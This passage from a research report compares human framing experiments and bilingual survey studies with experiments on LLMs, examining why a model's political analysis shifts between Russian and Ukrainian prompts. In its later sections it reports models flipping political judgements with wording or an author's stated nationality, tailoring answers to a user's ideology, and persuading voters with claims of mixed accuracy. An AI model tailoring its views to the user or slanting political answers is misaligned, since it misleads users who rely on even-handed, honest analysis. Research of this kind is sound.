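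A strong frame could change opinions even when participants also read a weak frame for the other side, and repeating a weak frame did little to make it more effective. Two strong opposing frames tended to cancel each other out. A weak frame sometimes backfired when it appeared beside a strong one, apparently because the comparison highlighted how poor its argument was. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition between frames changes their influence but doesn't eliminate it.

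Conversation can also expose people to competing frames. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) had people read an article on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some of them then discussed the subject. The framing effect persisted among people who talked only with others who had read the same article, but it disappeared in groups that mixed readers of the two articles.

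A real campaign can have a similar effect. Before Denmark's 2022 referendum on its opt-out from European Union defence cooperation, arguments about what the country stood to lose swayed voters at the start of the campaign but had much less effect by the end. By then voters had heard a lot of information and argument and had had time to make up their minds, so the decline may reflect firmer opinions as well as greater knowledge.

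### Political knowledge and existing opinions

In *Framing Theory*, Chong and Druckman note that some experiments found larger framing effects among people who know less about politics, while others found the opposite. People must know something about the consideration a frame stresses for it to affect them, but informed people are also more likely to have settled opinions. Chong and Druckman suggest that the results differ at least partly because studies failed to separate knowledge from prior opinion. Among people whose opinions are equally firm, those who know more should be more affected by framing, because they understand more of the considerations that a frame might use.

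Knowledge and values may also change how a frame works. In *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, Slothuus (2008) distinguished changes in how important people find a consideration from changes in what they believe about the issue. People who were moderately aware of politics or had weak political values showed both changes. Among people who were highly aware or had strong values, the frame worked only by changing importance. The expectancy-value account therefore describes some readers better than others.

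Existing opinions can matter less than theories of motivated reasoning suggest. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) examined many survey experiments that gave Americans political arguments or information. People on opposite sides, including those who had opposed the message at the start, usually moved towards it by similar small amounts, though they still disagreed with each other afterwards. This is evidence against a simple version of Prediction 5, about firm attitudes. However, the side someone takes is a poor measure of how firmly they hold the opinion, and most of Coppock's messages gave people reasons or facts instead of only changing the emphasis.

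### How large the effects are overall

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), the most comprehensive estimate of political framing effects, pooled 138 experiments. It found medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in more realistic experiments, where participants saw competing frames.

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and a d of about 0.5 is medium. If framing raises support for a policy by a medium amount, about 69% of people who read the favourable version will be more supportive than the average person who read the other version. The figure would be 58% for a small effect and 50% for no effect. On a seven-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 1.8, a medium effect is a change of 0.9 points and a small one is about 0.4. A medium effect could therefore turn a narrow majority into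 a minority, but most people would stay on the same side.

Behaviour might change less than attitudes for several reasons. Someone who becomes slightly more favourable to a charity after reading an article may still not donate, because donating costs money and takes effort. Voting and donating also depend on habits, friends and party loyalty, which one article is unlikely to change.

Effects outside the laboratory may be smaller still, because participants in an experiment have to read the message and researchers typically ask for their opinion a few minutes later. At home, the same people might skip the article, forget it within days or hear a rebuttal from a neighbour. Hopkins (2018) examined the American health care debate of 2009 and 2010, when opponents of reform warned that "death panels" would decide who received treatment, and concluded that such rhetoric had a limited but real influence.

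These averages also combine very different manipulations. The wording of the welfare question moved answers by about 40 points, while weak arguments about urban growth barely moved them. Researchers therefore can't use the averages to predict how much a particular frame will matter on a particular issue, let alone how much an LLM's answer will change when the prompt is in another language.

### Emphasis or new information

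Many emphasis experiments are open to Cacciatore and colleagues' objection that the two messages contain different information. For example, one article about a planned rally might report that police expect violence, while another reports that a court has upheld the group's right to march.

Leeper and Slothuus pressed this criticism in *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, a 2015 working paper that tried to separate the effect of emphasising a consideration from the effect of giving people information about it. In the words of their subtitle, information "more than emphasis" changes opinions. If they are right, much of what researchers have called framing is ordinary persuasion, and the pooled effect sizes overstate the effect of emphasis alone.

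A suitable experiment would give some participants an article with both facts about the rally, varying only which one appears in the headline, and give others an article with just one of the facts. Suppose, as an invented example, that support for the rally differs by 20 points between the groups that read different facts, but by only 4 points between the groups that read the same facts under different headlines. Emphasis would then explain about a fifth of the 20-point difference, and information would explain most of the rest. Real experiments must also account for what participants already knew, because a fact is only a reminder to readers who know it.

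McLeod and colleagues' reply, that a frame largely determines which facts a writer includes, applies here too. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) go further in their review of the psychology of framing, treating it as an unavoidable feature of human communication. They see framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information, whether the difference is a slight change of grammar or a completely different message. On this view, the information in a message is part of the explanation for a framing effect and shouldn't be treated as contamination.

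Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. Researchers who study how a newspaper influences its readers have little reason to exclude its choice of facts. But they need to hold the facts constant if they want to test whether people are irrational, since a new fact can be a good reason to change one's mind.

The dispute affects what researchers can mean by "identical content" when they study prompt language. In Smirnov's comparison, the model received the same document with equivalent requests, so neither prompt supplied extra facts. This is a stricter control than in most emphasis experiments on people, who often read two different articles. But the prompt language may also affect what the model draws from its training. For example, a Russian answer might mention a scandal that is not in the document and that the Ukrainian answer omits. The two answers would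 then rely on different information, even though the experimenter supplied the same content.

The answers also differ in content. Someone who reads the Russian analysis and someone who reads the Ukrainian one are in much the same position as the television viewers in Nelson and colleagues' study, because each has received a different selection of facts and arguments about the same subject. If their opinions differ afterwards, those selections may explain why, even though both analyses are of the same document.

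### Whether slanted AI text moves its readers

Several recent experiments tested whether political text from an LLM changes people's opinions. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had about 300 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a model with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no added slant. Participants gave their opinions on little-known political topics in one task and divided a city's budget as its mayor in another. They tended to move towards the model's slant, even when it conflicted with their own party's position.

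Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, measured how talking to a chatbot changed voters' support for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

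People usually read an LLM's analysis of a document instead of arguing with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, is more relevant here because it compared conversations with a single written message. In experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a message of about 200 words for one model and 52% more for another. The message alone still moved opinions by roughly 7 points on a 100-point scale, a substantial effect for a text that takes a minute to read, although it was written to persuade. An answer that leans to one side while trying to inform may have a smaller effect, or a larger one if readers trust it more.

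Factual claims accounted for much of the persuasion in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with information, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that had to avoid facts and evidence were much less persuasive. These findings agree with Leeper and Slothuus's view that information matters more than emphasis, though the information doesn't have to be true.

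None of the three teams gave the same political material to comparable readers in two languages. Lin and colleagues worked in countries with different languages, but the candidates, the parties and the voters' familiarity with them also differed, so the larger effect in Poland than in the United States can't be attributed to the Polish language.

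## Experiments that change the language people answer in

Researchers can separate the effect of language from that of country by studying bilingual people who live in the same place. If a survey randomly assigns each person one of two languages, a reliable difference between the two groups' answers must come from the language or the translation. This design is the closest human counterpart to changing the language of a prompt. The evidence comes mostly from survey research and psychology, with little from media studies. One exception is Flores and Coppock (2018), who tested how bilinguals respond to political candidates' advertisements in English and in Spanish.

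### Latinos interviewed in English and Spanish

American surveys of Latinos have long offered interviews in English or Spanish, and the two groups of respondents tend to answer differently. Lee (2001), in *Language-of-Interview Effects and Latino Mass Opinion*, found that neither sample composition, measurement error, nor a wish to give socially acceptable answers could fully explain the differences. Lee suggested that each language evokes its own meanings and experiences of being Latino in the United States.

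Lee and Pérez (2014) examined two large surveys, from 1989–90 and 2006, and found that answers to most of the opinion questions they tested differed by interview language. According to Pacific Standard's *Where Do Latinos Stand on Major Political Issues?*, people interviewed in English were more patriotic towards the United States and less willing to accept unequal chances in life. People interviewed in Spanish trusted officials more and wanted government to do more to solve problems. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for education, national origin, citizenship and generation, and they appeared even on questions of political fact.

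These respondents chose their interview language, however. Someone who prefers a Spanish interview may also have arrived in the country as an adult, live among other Spanish speakers and follow the news in Spanish, and statistical controls can't capture all of these differences. The surveys therefore show that the two groups differ, but not that the same person would answer differently in the other language.

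Later experiments tested this directly. *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered* (Pérez, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which researchers randomly assigned Latinos to English or Spanish. Those assigned to English reported stronger American and Latino identities, and weaker identities as Mexicans, Cubans or Puerto Ricans, than those assigned to Spanish. In the paper's own experiment, researchers assigned 1,645 bilingual Latino adults to one of the two languages and asked about four measures against COVID-19, such as a mask mandate and proof of vaccination in restaurants.

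The experiment compared two explanations for why language might matter. The cultural explanation is that a language activates the norms of the culture associated with it. Earlier research had linked Spanish with collectivism, which puts the community first, so Pérez and colleagues predicted that Spanish would increase support for the measures. The cognitive explanation is that people form opinions from whatever considerations come to mind, and that a language makes it easier to recall what they learned in it. Suppose a respondent learned three reasons to support a mask mandate and one to oppose it from English-language news, and one reason to support it and three to oppose it from Spanish-language news. If a question brings to mind only what the respondent learned in its language, the respondent will recall mostly reasons for the mandate when asked in English and mostly reasons against it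 when asked in Spanish.

The prediction based on culture failed. Respondents in the Spanish groups were 5 to 6 points less supportive on a 100-point scale than those who answered in English, a conventionally small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Respondents had also read a message from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that appealed either to their own health or to their community's. Among those who answered in English, which appeal they read made practically no difference.

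Pérez and colleagues think the cognitive explanation fits better because different information was available in the two languages. From January 2020 to June 2022, three English-language television networks broadcast an average of 754 COVID-19 stories each on their weekday evening news, compared with about 475 on each of two Spanish-language networks. Misinformation about the disease was also more common in Spanish, especially online. This resembles Prediction 2, that answers shift towards the media content in a language. But the researchers measured the information available, not what their respondents had watched, and a fluent bilingual could have followed the pandemic entirely in English. They also warn against ruling out the cultural explanation based on one topic, two years into the pandemic, when many people were tired of it.

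### Estonian and Russian

Many people in Estonia speak both Estonian and Russian. Russian has a future tense, while Estonian speakers use the present tense to talk about the future. Pérez and Tavits (2017), in *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, argued that this makes the future seem closer to Estonian speakers and so makes them more willing to make sacrifices now for a later benefit. They assigned 1,200 bilingual adults to answer in one of the two languages. Those who answered in Estonian were more supportive of an environmental tax on petrol and more likely to describe themselves as people who keep working at dull tasks to get ahead. The language made no detectable difference to support for criminalising prostitution, a policy with no obvious connection to time.

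Russian nouns also have grammatical gender, and Estonian nouns don't. In another experiment with 1,200 bilinguals, *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality* (Pérez and Tavits, 2019) found that people who answered in Estonian expressed more liberal attitudes to gender equality than those who answered in Russian. A second experiment produced the same result and found no such difference in attitudes unrelated to gender. The study also found some evidence that the effect weakened when the survey drew attention to social norms about acceptable behaviour.

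A language's social position may matter as well as its grammar. Russian is a minority language in Estonia, and *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (Pérez and Tavits, 2018) found that bilinguals who answered in Russian ranked ethnic relations as a more important political issue and were more likely to identify the country's anti-minority party correctly. WashU's *Voicing Politics* (2022), an article about Pérez and Tavits's book on this research, adds that speaking the minority language made ethnic concerns more prominent even for members of the ethnic majority.

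These experiments are good evidence that changing the language of a survey can change political answers. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because Estonian and Russian differ in tense, gender, social position and media. When asked in Russian about a petrol tax, respondents might think of the future as more distant, but they might just as easily remember something they heard on Russian television. Language didn't affect answers to some questions, such as the one on prostitution, so people probably don't simply agree more often in one language. But what they have heard about each topic could still explain the differences.

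### How much grammar explains

The idea that the structure of a language influences its speakers' thought is called linguistic relativity, or the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. Few scholars now defend the strong version, in which language determines what people can think. Pérez and Tavits rely on a milder version from the linguist Dan Slobin, called "thinking for speaking", in which people must attend to the distinctions their grammar requires when they speak. For example, someone who says in Russian that a friend arrived has to choose a masculine or feminine verb ending, and so has to consider the friend's sex, which an Estonian speaker needn't do.

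Other researchers have tested this idea outside Estonia. *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior* reports experiments in which bilinguals made economic decisions, using 12 pairs of languages that differ in how they express time. Participants tended to value future events less when the language separated the present from the future more clearly. With so many pairs, the result is less likely to come from the history or media of one country. On gender, Liu (2017) studied Romanian–Hungarian bilinguals in Transylvania in *Linguistic Origins of Gender Equality* and reached a conclusion similar to that of Pérez and Tavits.

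The explanation from tense faces strong objections. *Low-certainty modals not future tenses cause increased psychological discounting in English* compared English with Dutch and attributed the lower value English speakers put on future rewards to words that express uncertainty, such as "may" and "might". In a critique with the same title as the book, *Voicing Politics*, Anderson (2025) accepts that switching languages changed the answers in Estonia but rejects grammar as the reason. Anderson argues that both Estonian and Russian can express the future through aspect, which marks whether an action is complete.

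Anderson also objects to the question that asked respondents to name the "most nationalist" political party. Every available Russian translation of "nationalist" suggests "anti-Russian", so the Russian question may have contained a hint that the Estonian one lacked. The same problem arises within English when a question says "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor". The objection is convincing for that question, but it does not obviously explain why people who answered in Russian also ranked ethnic relations as more important. Anderson claims more broadly that all communication relies on unspoken context, which varies between languages and which no questionnaire can control. If so, a perfectly equivalent translation of a political question may not exist.

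### Automatic associations and cultural cues

Language can also affect attitudes that people don't state openly. In an implicit association test, participants sort names and words as fast as they can, and researchers infer from their speed which ones they associate. Ogunnaike, Dunham and Banaji (2010) gave such tests to Moroccans in Arabic and French, and to Hispanic Americans in Spanish and English. The Moroccans favoured their own group more strongly in Arabic, and the Hispanic Americans favoured theirs more strongly in Spanish. Danziger and Ward (2010) tested Arab Israelis fluent in Arabic and Hebrew, and found that their automatic preference for Arab over Jewish names was weaker in Hebrew.

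Grammar is an unlikely explanation, since sorting names and single words requires no sentences. Each language probably reminds participants of the people they usually speak it with and the situations they usually use it in. However, these tests measure associations rather than considered opinions, and a small difference in sorting speed does not necessarily affect how someone votes.

A similar change can occur without a change of language. Hong and colleagues (2000) showed Hong Kong students either Chinese symbols, such as a dragon, or American ones, such as the Statue of Liberty, and then a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group. Students who had seen the Chinese symbols were more likely to attribute the fish's behaviour to the group's influence than to something about the fish itself. Psychologists call this cultural frame switching, where "frame" means a whole set of cultural assumptions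 and is broader than the frame of a news report. The experiment suggests that language is one of several cues that can activate what a bicultural person has learned from each culture.

Memory experiments provide more direct evidence that such knowledge can be tied to a language. Marian and Kaushanskaya (2007) asked Mandarin–English bilinguals to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. They were more likely to name the Statue of Liberty when asked in English and a statue of Mao when asked in Mandarin. Both answers are correct and neither version of the question favours one statue, so the language affected which correct answer came to mind.

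The same mechanism could make it hard to test Prediction 1, that answers differ in weights and not facts. WashU reports Tavits's view that people in the United States recall civic facts more easily in English because they learned them almost entirely in English. Someone who fails to name a senator in a Spanish interview may still know the name. If an LLM omits a fact in one language, the cause could similarly be a failure of recall rather than a different belief or a judgement that the fact is unimportant.

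### The foreign-language effect

In most of these experiments, participants knew both languages well. Other psychological research compares how people answer in their native language and in one they learned mainly in class. Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012), in *The Foreign-Language Effect*, found that using the foreign language can remove a well-known equivalence framing effect.

Keysar and colleagues used versions of the disease problem, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. One group was 121 American students, native English speakers who had learned Japanese. In English, 77% chose the certain option when the problem described lives saved, compared with 47% when it described deaths. In Japanese, the wording made no significant difference. The researchers got the same result with Koreans using English and with native English speakers in Paris using French.

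Random choices by participants who barely understood the foreign language could also have removed the effect. To check this, the researchers gave 84 native English speakers a problem in Spanish about saving jobs. Of those who read about jobs saved, 75% chose the certain option, compared with 71% of those who read about jobs lost. A third group read a version in which the certain option saved only 1,000 jobs, far fewer than the gamble would save on average. Only 14% of this group chose the certain option, so the students had evidently understood the text.

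*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review of later research, reports that studies with other languages have replicated the reduction in framing effects. Foreign-language effects tend to be strongest when a problem involves emotion and a verbal description. They are often absent from tasks that rely on logic or numbers, or that show gambles with little text. For example, *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* found that using a foreign language did not protect people from outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) or from certain errors about probability.

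The evidence on moral judgement is similarly mixed. *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, a meta-analysis by Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), found that people using a foreign language were less averse to risk and more willing to accept harm for a better overall outcome. But *Beyond Trolleyology* cites another meta-analysis that found only a very small moral effect, and only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim.

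The most popular explanation is emotional distance. Words such as "death" and "cancer" produce weaker physical reactions in a language that people learned formally after early childhood, so a description in terms of deaths may seem less alarming. However, *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* reports that weaker arousal mostly did not predict which participants changed their decisions. Low proficiency does not seem to be the cause either, since Circi and colleagues found that the similarity of the two languages made a difference to the moral effect but proficiency did not.

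### Which explanations could apply to an LLM

Memories tied to a language have the clearest counterpart in an LLM, which this report earlier compared to a bilingual reader of two national presses. But unlike a model, a person remembers when and where they learned something, and a model may also carry knowledge between languages more freely. So researchers have to measure how much a model's answers depend on the language of its sources.

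A model may also follow the norms of the readers that the prompt language suggests, much as bilinguals may express the attitudes they associate with the people they usually address in each language. Given the Estonian finding that social norms may weaken the effect of language, researchers could test this by telling the model in both languages what standard of analysis the reader expects.

Grammar is a poor explanation for the difference Smirnov found. Russian and Ukrainian are closely related, both have grammatical gender and a future tense, and neither has a grammatical rule that would make civil society organisations seem more or less legitimate. Grammar could still influence a model, because each word it writes affects the words that follow. For example, a model writing in Russian has to choose gendered forms that Estonian lacks, and those choices might influence the rest of its answer.

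Emotional distance has no clear counterpart in a language model. A model has no skin response or childhood language, and it learned even its weaker languages largely from texts by native speakers. It may be less capable in a language with little training data, but proficiency does not seem to drive the effect in people. If an equivalence frame changed a model's answers less in Romansh than in English, calling this a foreign-language effect would not explain the result.

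### What happens to Prediction 6

Prediction 6 is that a faithful translation of a neutral question should leave the judgement unchanged. The experiments in Estonia and with Latinos are evidence against this in people, because randomly assigning participants to a language changed their political answers. Defenders of the prediction can reply, following Anderson, that the translations weren't faithful, which is hard to refute for the political experiments.

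Some research on the foreign-language effect avoids the difficulty by testing two groups, with each language native to one and foreign to the other. The 2026 review describes an experiment in which native Spanish speakers and native English speakers answered moral dilemmas, with each group using the other's language as its foreign language. Both groups responded differently in their foreign language than in their native one. If a loaded word in the Spanish translation had caused the difference, Spanish should have pushed both groups the same way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against Prediction 6 than the political surveys, although it concerns moral choices and the average effect in such research is very small.

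Prediction 6 thus fails for people and perhaps for LLMs too. Framing researchers may still be right about the effects of messages, because they nearly always kept the language constant in their experiments and so could ignore the knowledge and habits that a language brings to mind. When the language changes, those influences change too, even if the message contains no new frame. In Scheufele and Tewksbury's terms, a language that makes some considerations easier to recall works through accessibility, which they associate with priming more than with framing. Pérez and Tavits likewise describe the minority language in Estonia as priming ethnic divisions.

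People's answers also shift with language, but the human results don't suggest that the shift in an LLM should be large. The bilingual Latinos, who chose answers on a scale, differed by only 5 to 6 points between languages in their support for COVID-19 measures. The two LLM analyses in Smirnov's comparison reached opposite conclusions about whether civil society actors were legitimate. The two results have no common scale, but such a reversal would be surprising if the model were merely behaving like a typical bilingual respondent.

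## Experiments on LLMs with changed wording, source or user

Researchers have tested whether framing affects models within one language by changing a single thing, such as the wording of a question, the named author of a text or the description of the user. If framing has no effect there, it is unlikely to explain a shift between languages. The results also indicate whether such changes can reverse a model's political judgement, as changing the language did in Smirnov's comparison.

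### Gains and losses

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models choices much like the disease problem. The certain option saved a third of what was at risk, while the gamble saved either everything or nothing. Each of the four scenarios had one version describing what would be saved and another describing what would be lost. All six models chose the certain option less often in the loss version, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick was the most affected, choosing it 84% of the time in the gain version and 5% in the loss version.

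The researchers also gave the scenarios to 198 students. Among decisions made with little or no extra information, the difference was 19 points. But the students always saw two topics worded as gains and then two others worded as losses, so this figure mixes the effect of wording with the effects of topic and fatigue.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, made a fairer comparison by giving the same risky choices to 20 models and 360 Americans. Conversational models were considerably more sensitive than people to whether the choices were worded as gains or losses. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, were insensitive to this wording. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

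Reasoning seems to help less when a model gives advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked seven models whether someone should take a major step, such as having a treatment or making an investment. One version of each prompt might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and the other a 40% chance of not getting it. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and their answers differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. The figure was also about a third for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models in the study by Ge and colleagues. A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated payoffs, but whether to have an operation also depends on how much the patient fears each outcome, and political judgements are more like that decision.

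Only 0.63% of cases changed from yes to no or from no to yes. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues restated the probability in a standard form, and the share of answers that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. The same method cannot remove the effect of prompt language, because every prompt has to be in some language.

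In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each of 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews. For example, a statement that the reviewer "can't complain" about the price might be followed by a clause saying the quality is poor. Additions that changed more people's judgement of whether a statement was positive also tended to change the judgements of all eleven models, with correlations of at least 0.52. However, the added clause contains new information, so this is not equivalence framing, and the researchers chose product reviews partly to avoid people's existing political opinions.

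### Contested terms and political premises

The most direct evidence on politics comes from *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and three closed models, available only through a company's service. The questions covered ten contentious topics, such as abortion, immigration and the war in Ukraine, across the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Because some topics did not apply in every country, there were 23 combinations of topic and country.

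The prompts in one set differed only in politically contested terms. For example, one version of a British question was about sending military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other was about sending it to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation". Another set used premises associated with each side of a debate. On immigration, one premise was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another was that immigration lowers wages and takes Americans' jobs.

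Models either rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale or answered a question in up to 50 words. Three of the tested models then scored the written answers on the same scale, without being told which model wrote each answer or which version of the prompt it responded to. When people checked 200 of these scores, 95% were within one point of the score the person gave.

The shift is the average score under one side's wording minus the average under the other side's. Across all models and both formats, it was 0.74 points for contested terms (about 18% of the scale's range) and 1.14 points for premises (about 28%). Every model moved in the expected direction in both formats, but by very different amounts.

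| Change to the prompt | Answer format | Shift in open-weight models | Shift in closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | Five-point scale | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.16 to 1.01 |
| Contested terms | Written answer | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Premises | Five-point scale | 0.37 to 1.26 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| Premises | Written answer | 1.02 to 2.21 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

Changing only the terms reversed the side that open-weight models took in 16.9% of matched pairs, compared with 4.2% for closed models. The closed models differed widely on the five-point scale, where GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Open-weight models changed sides less often in written answers (9.8% of pairs) than on the scale (24.0%), though the figure for written answers ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored them.

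The two premises are separate claims, so the larger shift for premises doesn't show that presentation alone had a larger effect. A model could agree, without contradiction, that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and that immigration lowers some wages. Suppose it rates its agreement with each claim 4 out of 5. The researchers reverse the second score, because agreeing with that claim counts against immigration, so the 4 becomes a 2. The measured shift is then two points, even though the model's position on immigration hasn't changed.

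Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that open-weight models agreed on average with both sides' statements in about a fifth of the combinations of topic and country, and that these cases produced 38% of the measured shift. Written answers have a similar problem. If a user asks how immigration lowers wages, the question presupposes that it does, and a model that simply answers it will sound opposed to immigration.

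Swapping contested terms comes closer to changing only the presentation, but the versions still differ in meaning. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began, and "regime" suggests an illegitimate government. A model whose answers generally favor military aid might still disagree with a statement that calls Ukraine's government a regime. In a written answer, it can support the aid and reject the description. This could partly explain why the terms had a larger effect on the five-point scale than in written answers for nine of the ten models, though the two formats also differ in other ways.

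Translating a political prompt can change its framing. "Special military operation" is the Russian government's name for its war in Ukraine. A translator who used it in a Russian prompt because it is common in the Russian press would add a frame that the English word "invasion" doesn't contain. The risk depends on the topic, since contested terms shifted answers by 1.10 points on Gaza but only 0.28 on immigration.

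### Opposing frames in the same prompt

Prediction 3 is that supplying opposing frames together shrinks the shift. Part of Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment seems to test this. Before choosing, a model could read up to four of seven cards with more information about the two options. One card described outcomes as what would be saved and another as what would be lost, so a model that read both saw both kinds of wording. In all six models, the original wording had a smaller effect with two cards than with none. For GPT-4.1, the effect fell from 62 points with no cards to 11 with two and 4 with four. But for GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four.

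The content of the cards is a more likely reason for the decrease than competition between frames. Most cards gave reasons against the gamble, which could have pushed models towards the certain option however the scenario was worded. When models could read three or four cards, they nearly always opened the one about the worst case. In a scenario already worded as losses, that card repeated the loss frame instead of supplying the opposing one.

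*Silent Arbitration* (2026) comes closer to politics but tests instructions instead of frames. An instruction to take a side tells the model what to write, while a frame only gives it a reason to judge the issue in a certain way. In the study, models received pairs of conflicting instructions with equal authority. For political pairs, 76% of the answers that looked like compromises were at the midpoint between the two positions, and most of the rest leaned in the same direction. The order of the instructions also affected the average position.

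A proper test would give a model each side's frame alone and then both together, as Sniderman and Theriault did with people, and would also vary how strong the frames are. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), which studies how models pass information to each other, adapted Chong and Druckman's distinction between strong and weak frames. An LLM rated the paper's strong frames as more applicable and persuasive than its weak ones.

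### The same text with a different author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether the stated author of a text affects how a model judges it. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 social, political and health topics. All four then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt named no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed LLM, or one of the four models.

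When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% whichever model wrote the statements and whichever rated them. Attributing the same statements to someone from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 percentage points across all topics. On international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

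Individual ratings sometimes changed much more. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% rating was that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle and that a Chinese person would be expected to support that principle.

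Prediction 4 is that a frame moves judgement more when its source is trusted. The researchers saw no drop in agreement when statements on environmental topics were attributed to Chinese authors, so the models didn't simply distrust those authors. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded health care was 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA". The reason it gave was that the statement didn't match the American health system.

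Germani and Spitale argue that models associate each nationality with its government's position and give lower ratings to statements that don't fit it. This differs from the effect of a newspaper's credibility in Druckman's experiments. People might even find a speaker more convincing for departing from the expected view, since a Chinese citizen who publicly supports Taiwan's independence, for example, has little to gain from it.

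The experiment therefore gives Prediction 4 little support, though it isn't a full test. Nobody asked the models how much they trusted each author. The experiment also measured whether the models agreed with the statement, not whether reading it changed their position on Taiwan or health care. *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, by Dai, Cao and colleagues, provides a different kind of evidence that sources matter. In its tests of which political news articles LLMs cite, the outlet mattered more than what the article said. A preference for certain outlets may reflect trust, or how often those outlets appear in the training data.

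### Answers adapted to the user

All these experiments changed something about the issue or the text. Models may also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied views. It is a rival explanation for the shift between languages because it doesn't require a frame.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested whether LLMs answer differently depending on the user by placing a short biography of the user before unchanged survey questions. The 2,700 biographies combined different political ideologies, races, genders, ages and levels of education. One pair described a Black man in his forties with a secondary education, who was liberal in one version and conservative in the other. In the six open-weight models with usable data, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points on the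 five-point scale. The differences were 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects than ideology.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, studied the same tendency in six models with questions from established political surveys, focusing on the 500 American opinion poll questions that divided Democrats and Republicans the most. When the prompt didn't describe the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of these questions. When it began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. Calling the user a progressive Democrat raised the share only to between 85% and 93%. By the study's main measure, which compares the full distributions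 of answers, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

The models may have moved so little to the left because they already treated the user as someone with progressive views. When Törnberg and Schimmel gave no description of the user and asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models picked the one favoured by Democrats 75% of the time. They picked it 87% of the time when the user was described as a progressive Democrat, and 19% when the user was described as a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the likely user, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies, and often gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. A model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced it, but these replies show that a model can link a prompt's format to a kind of person.

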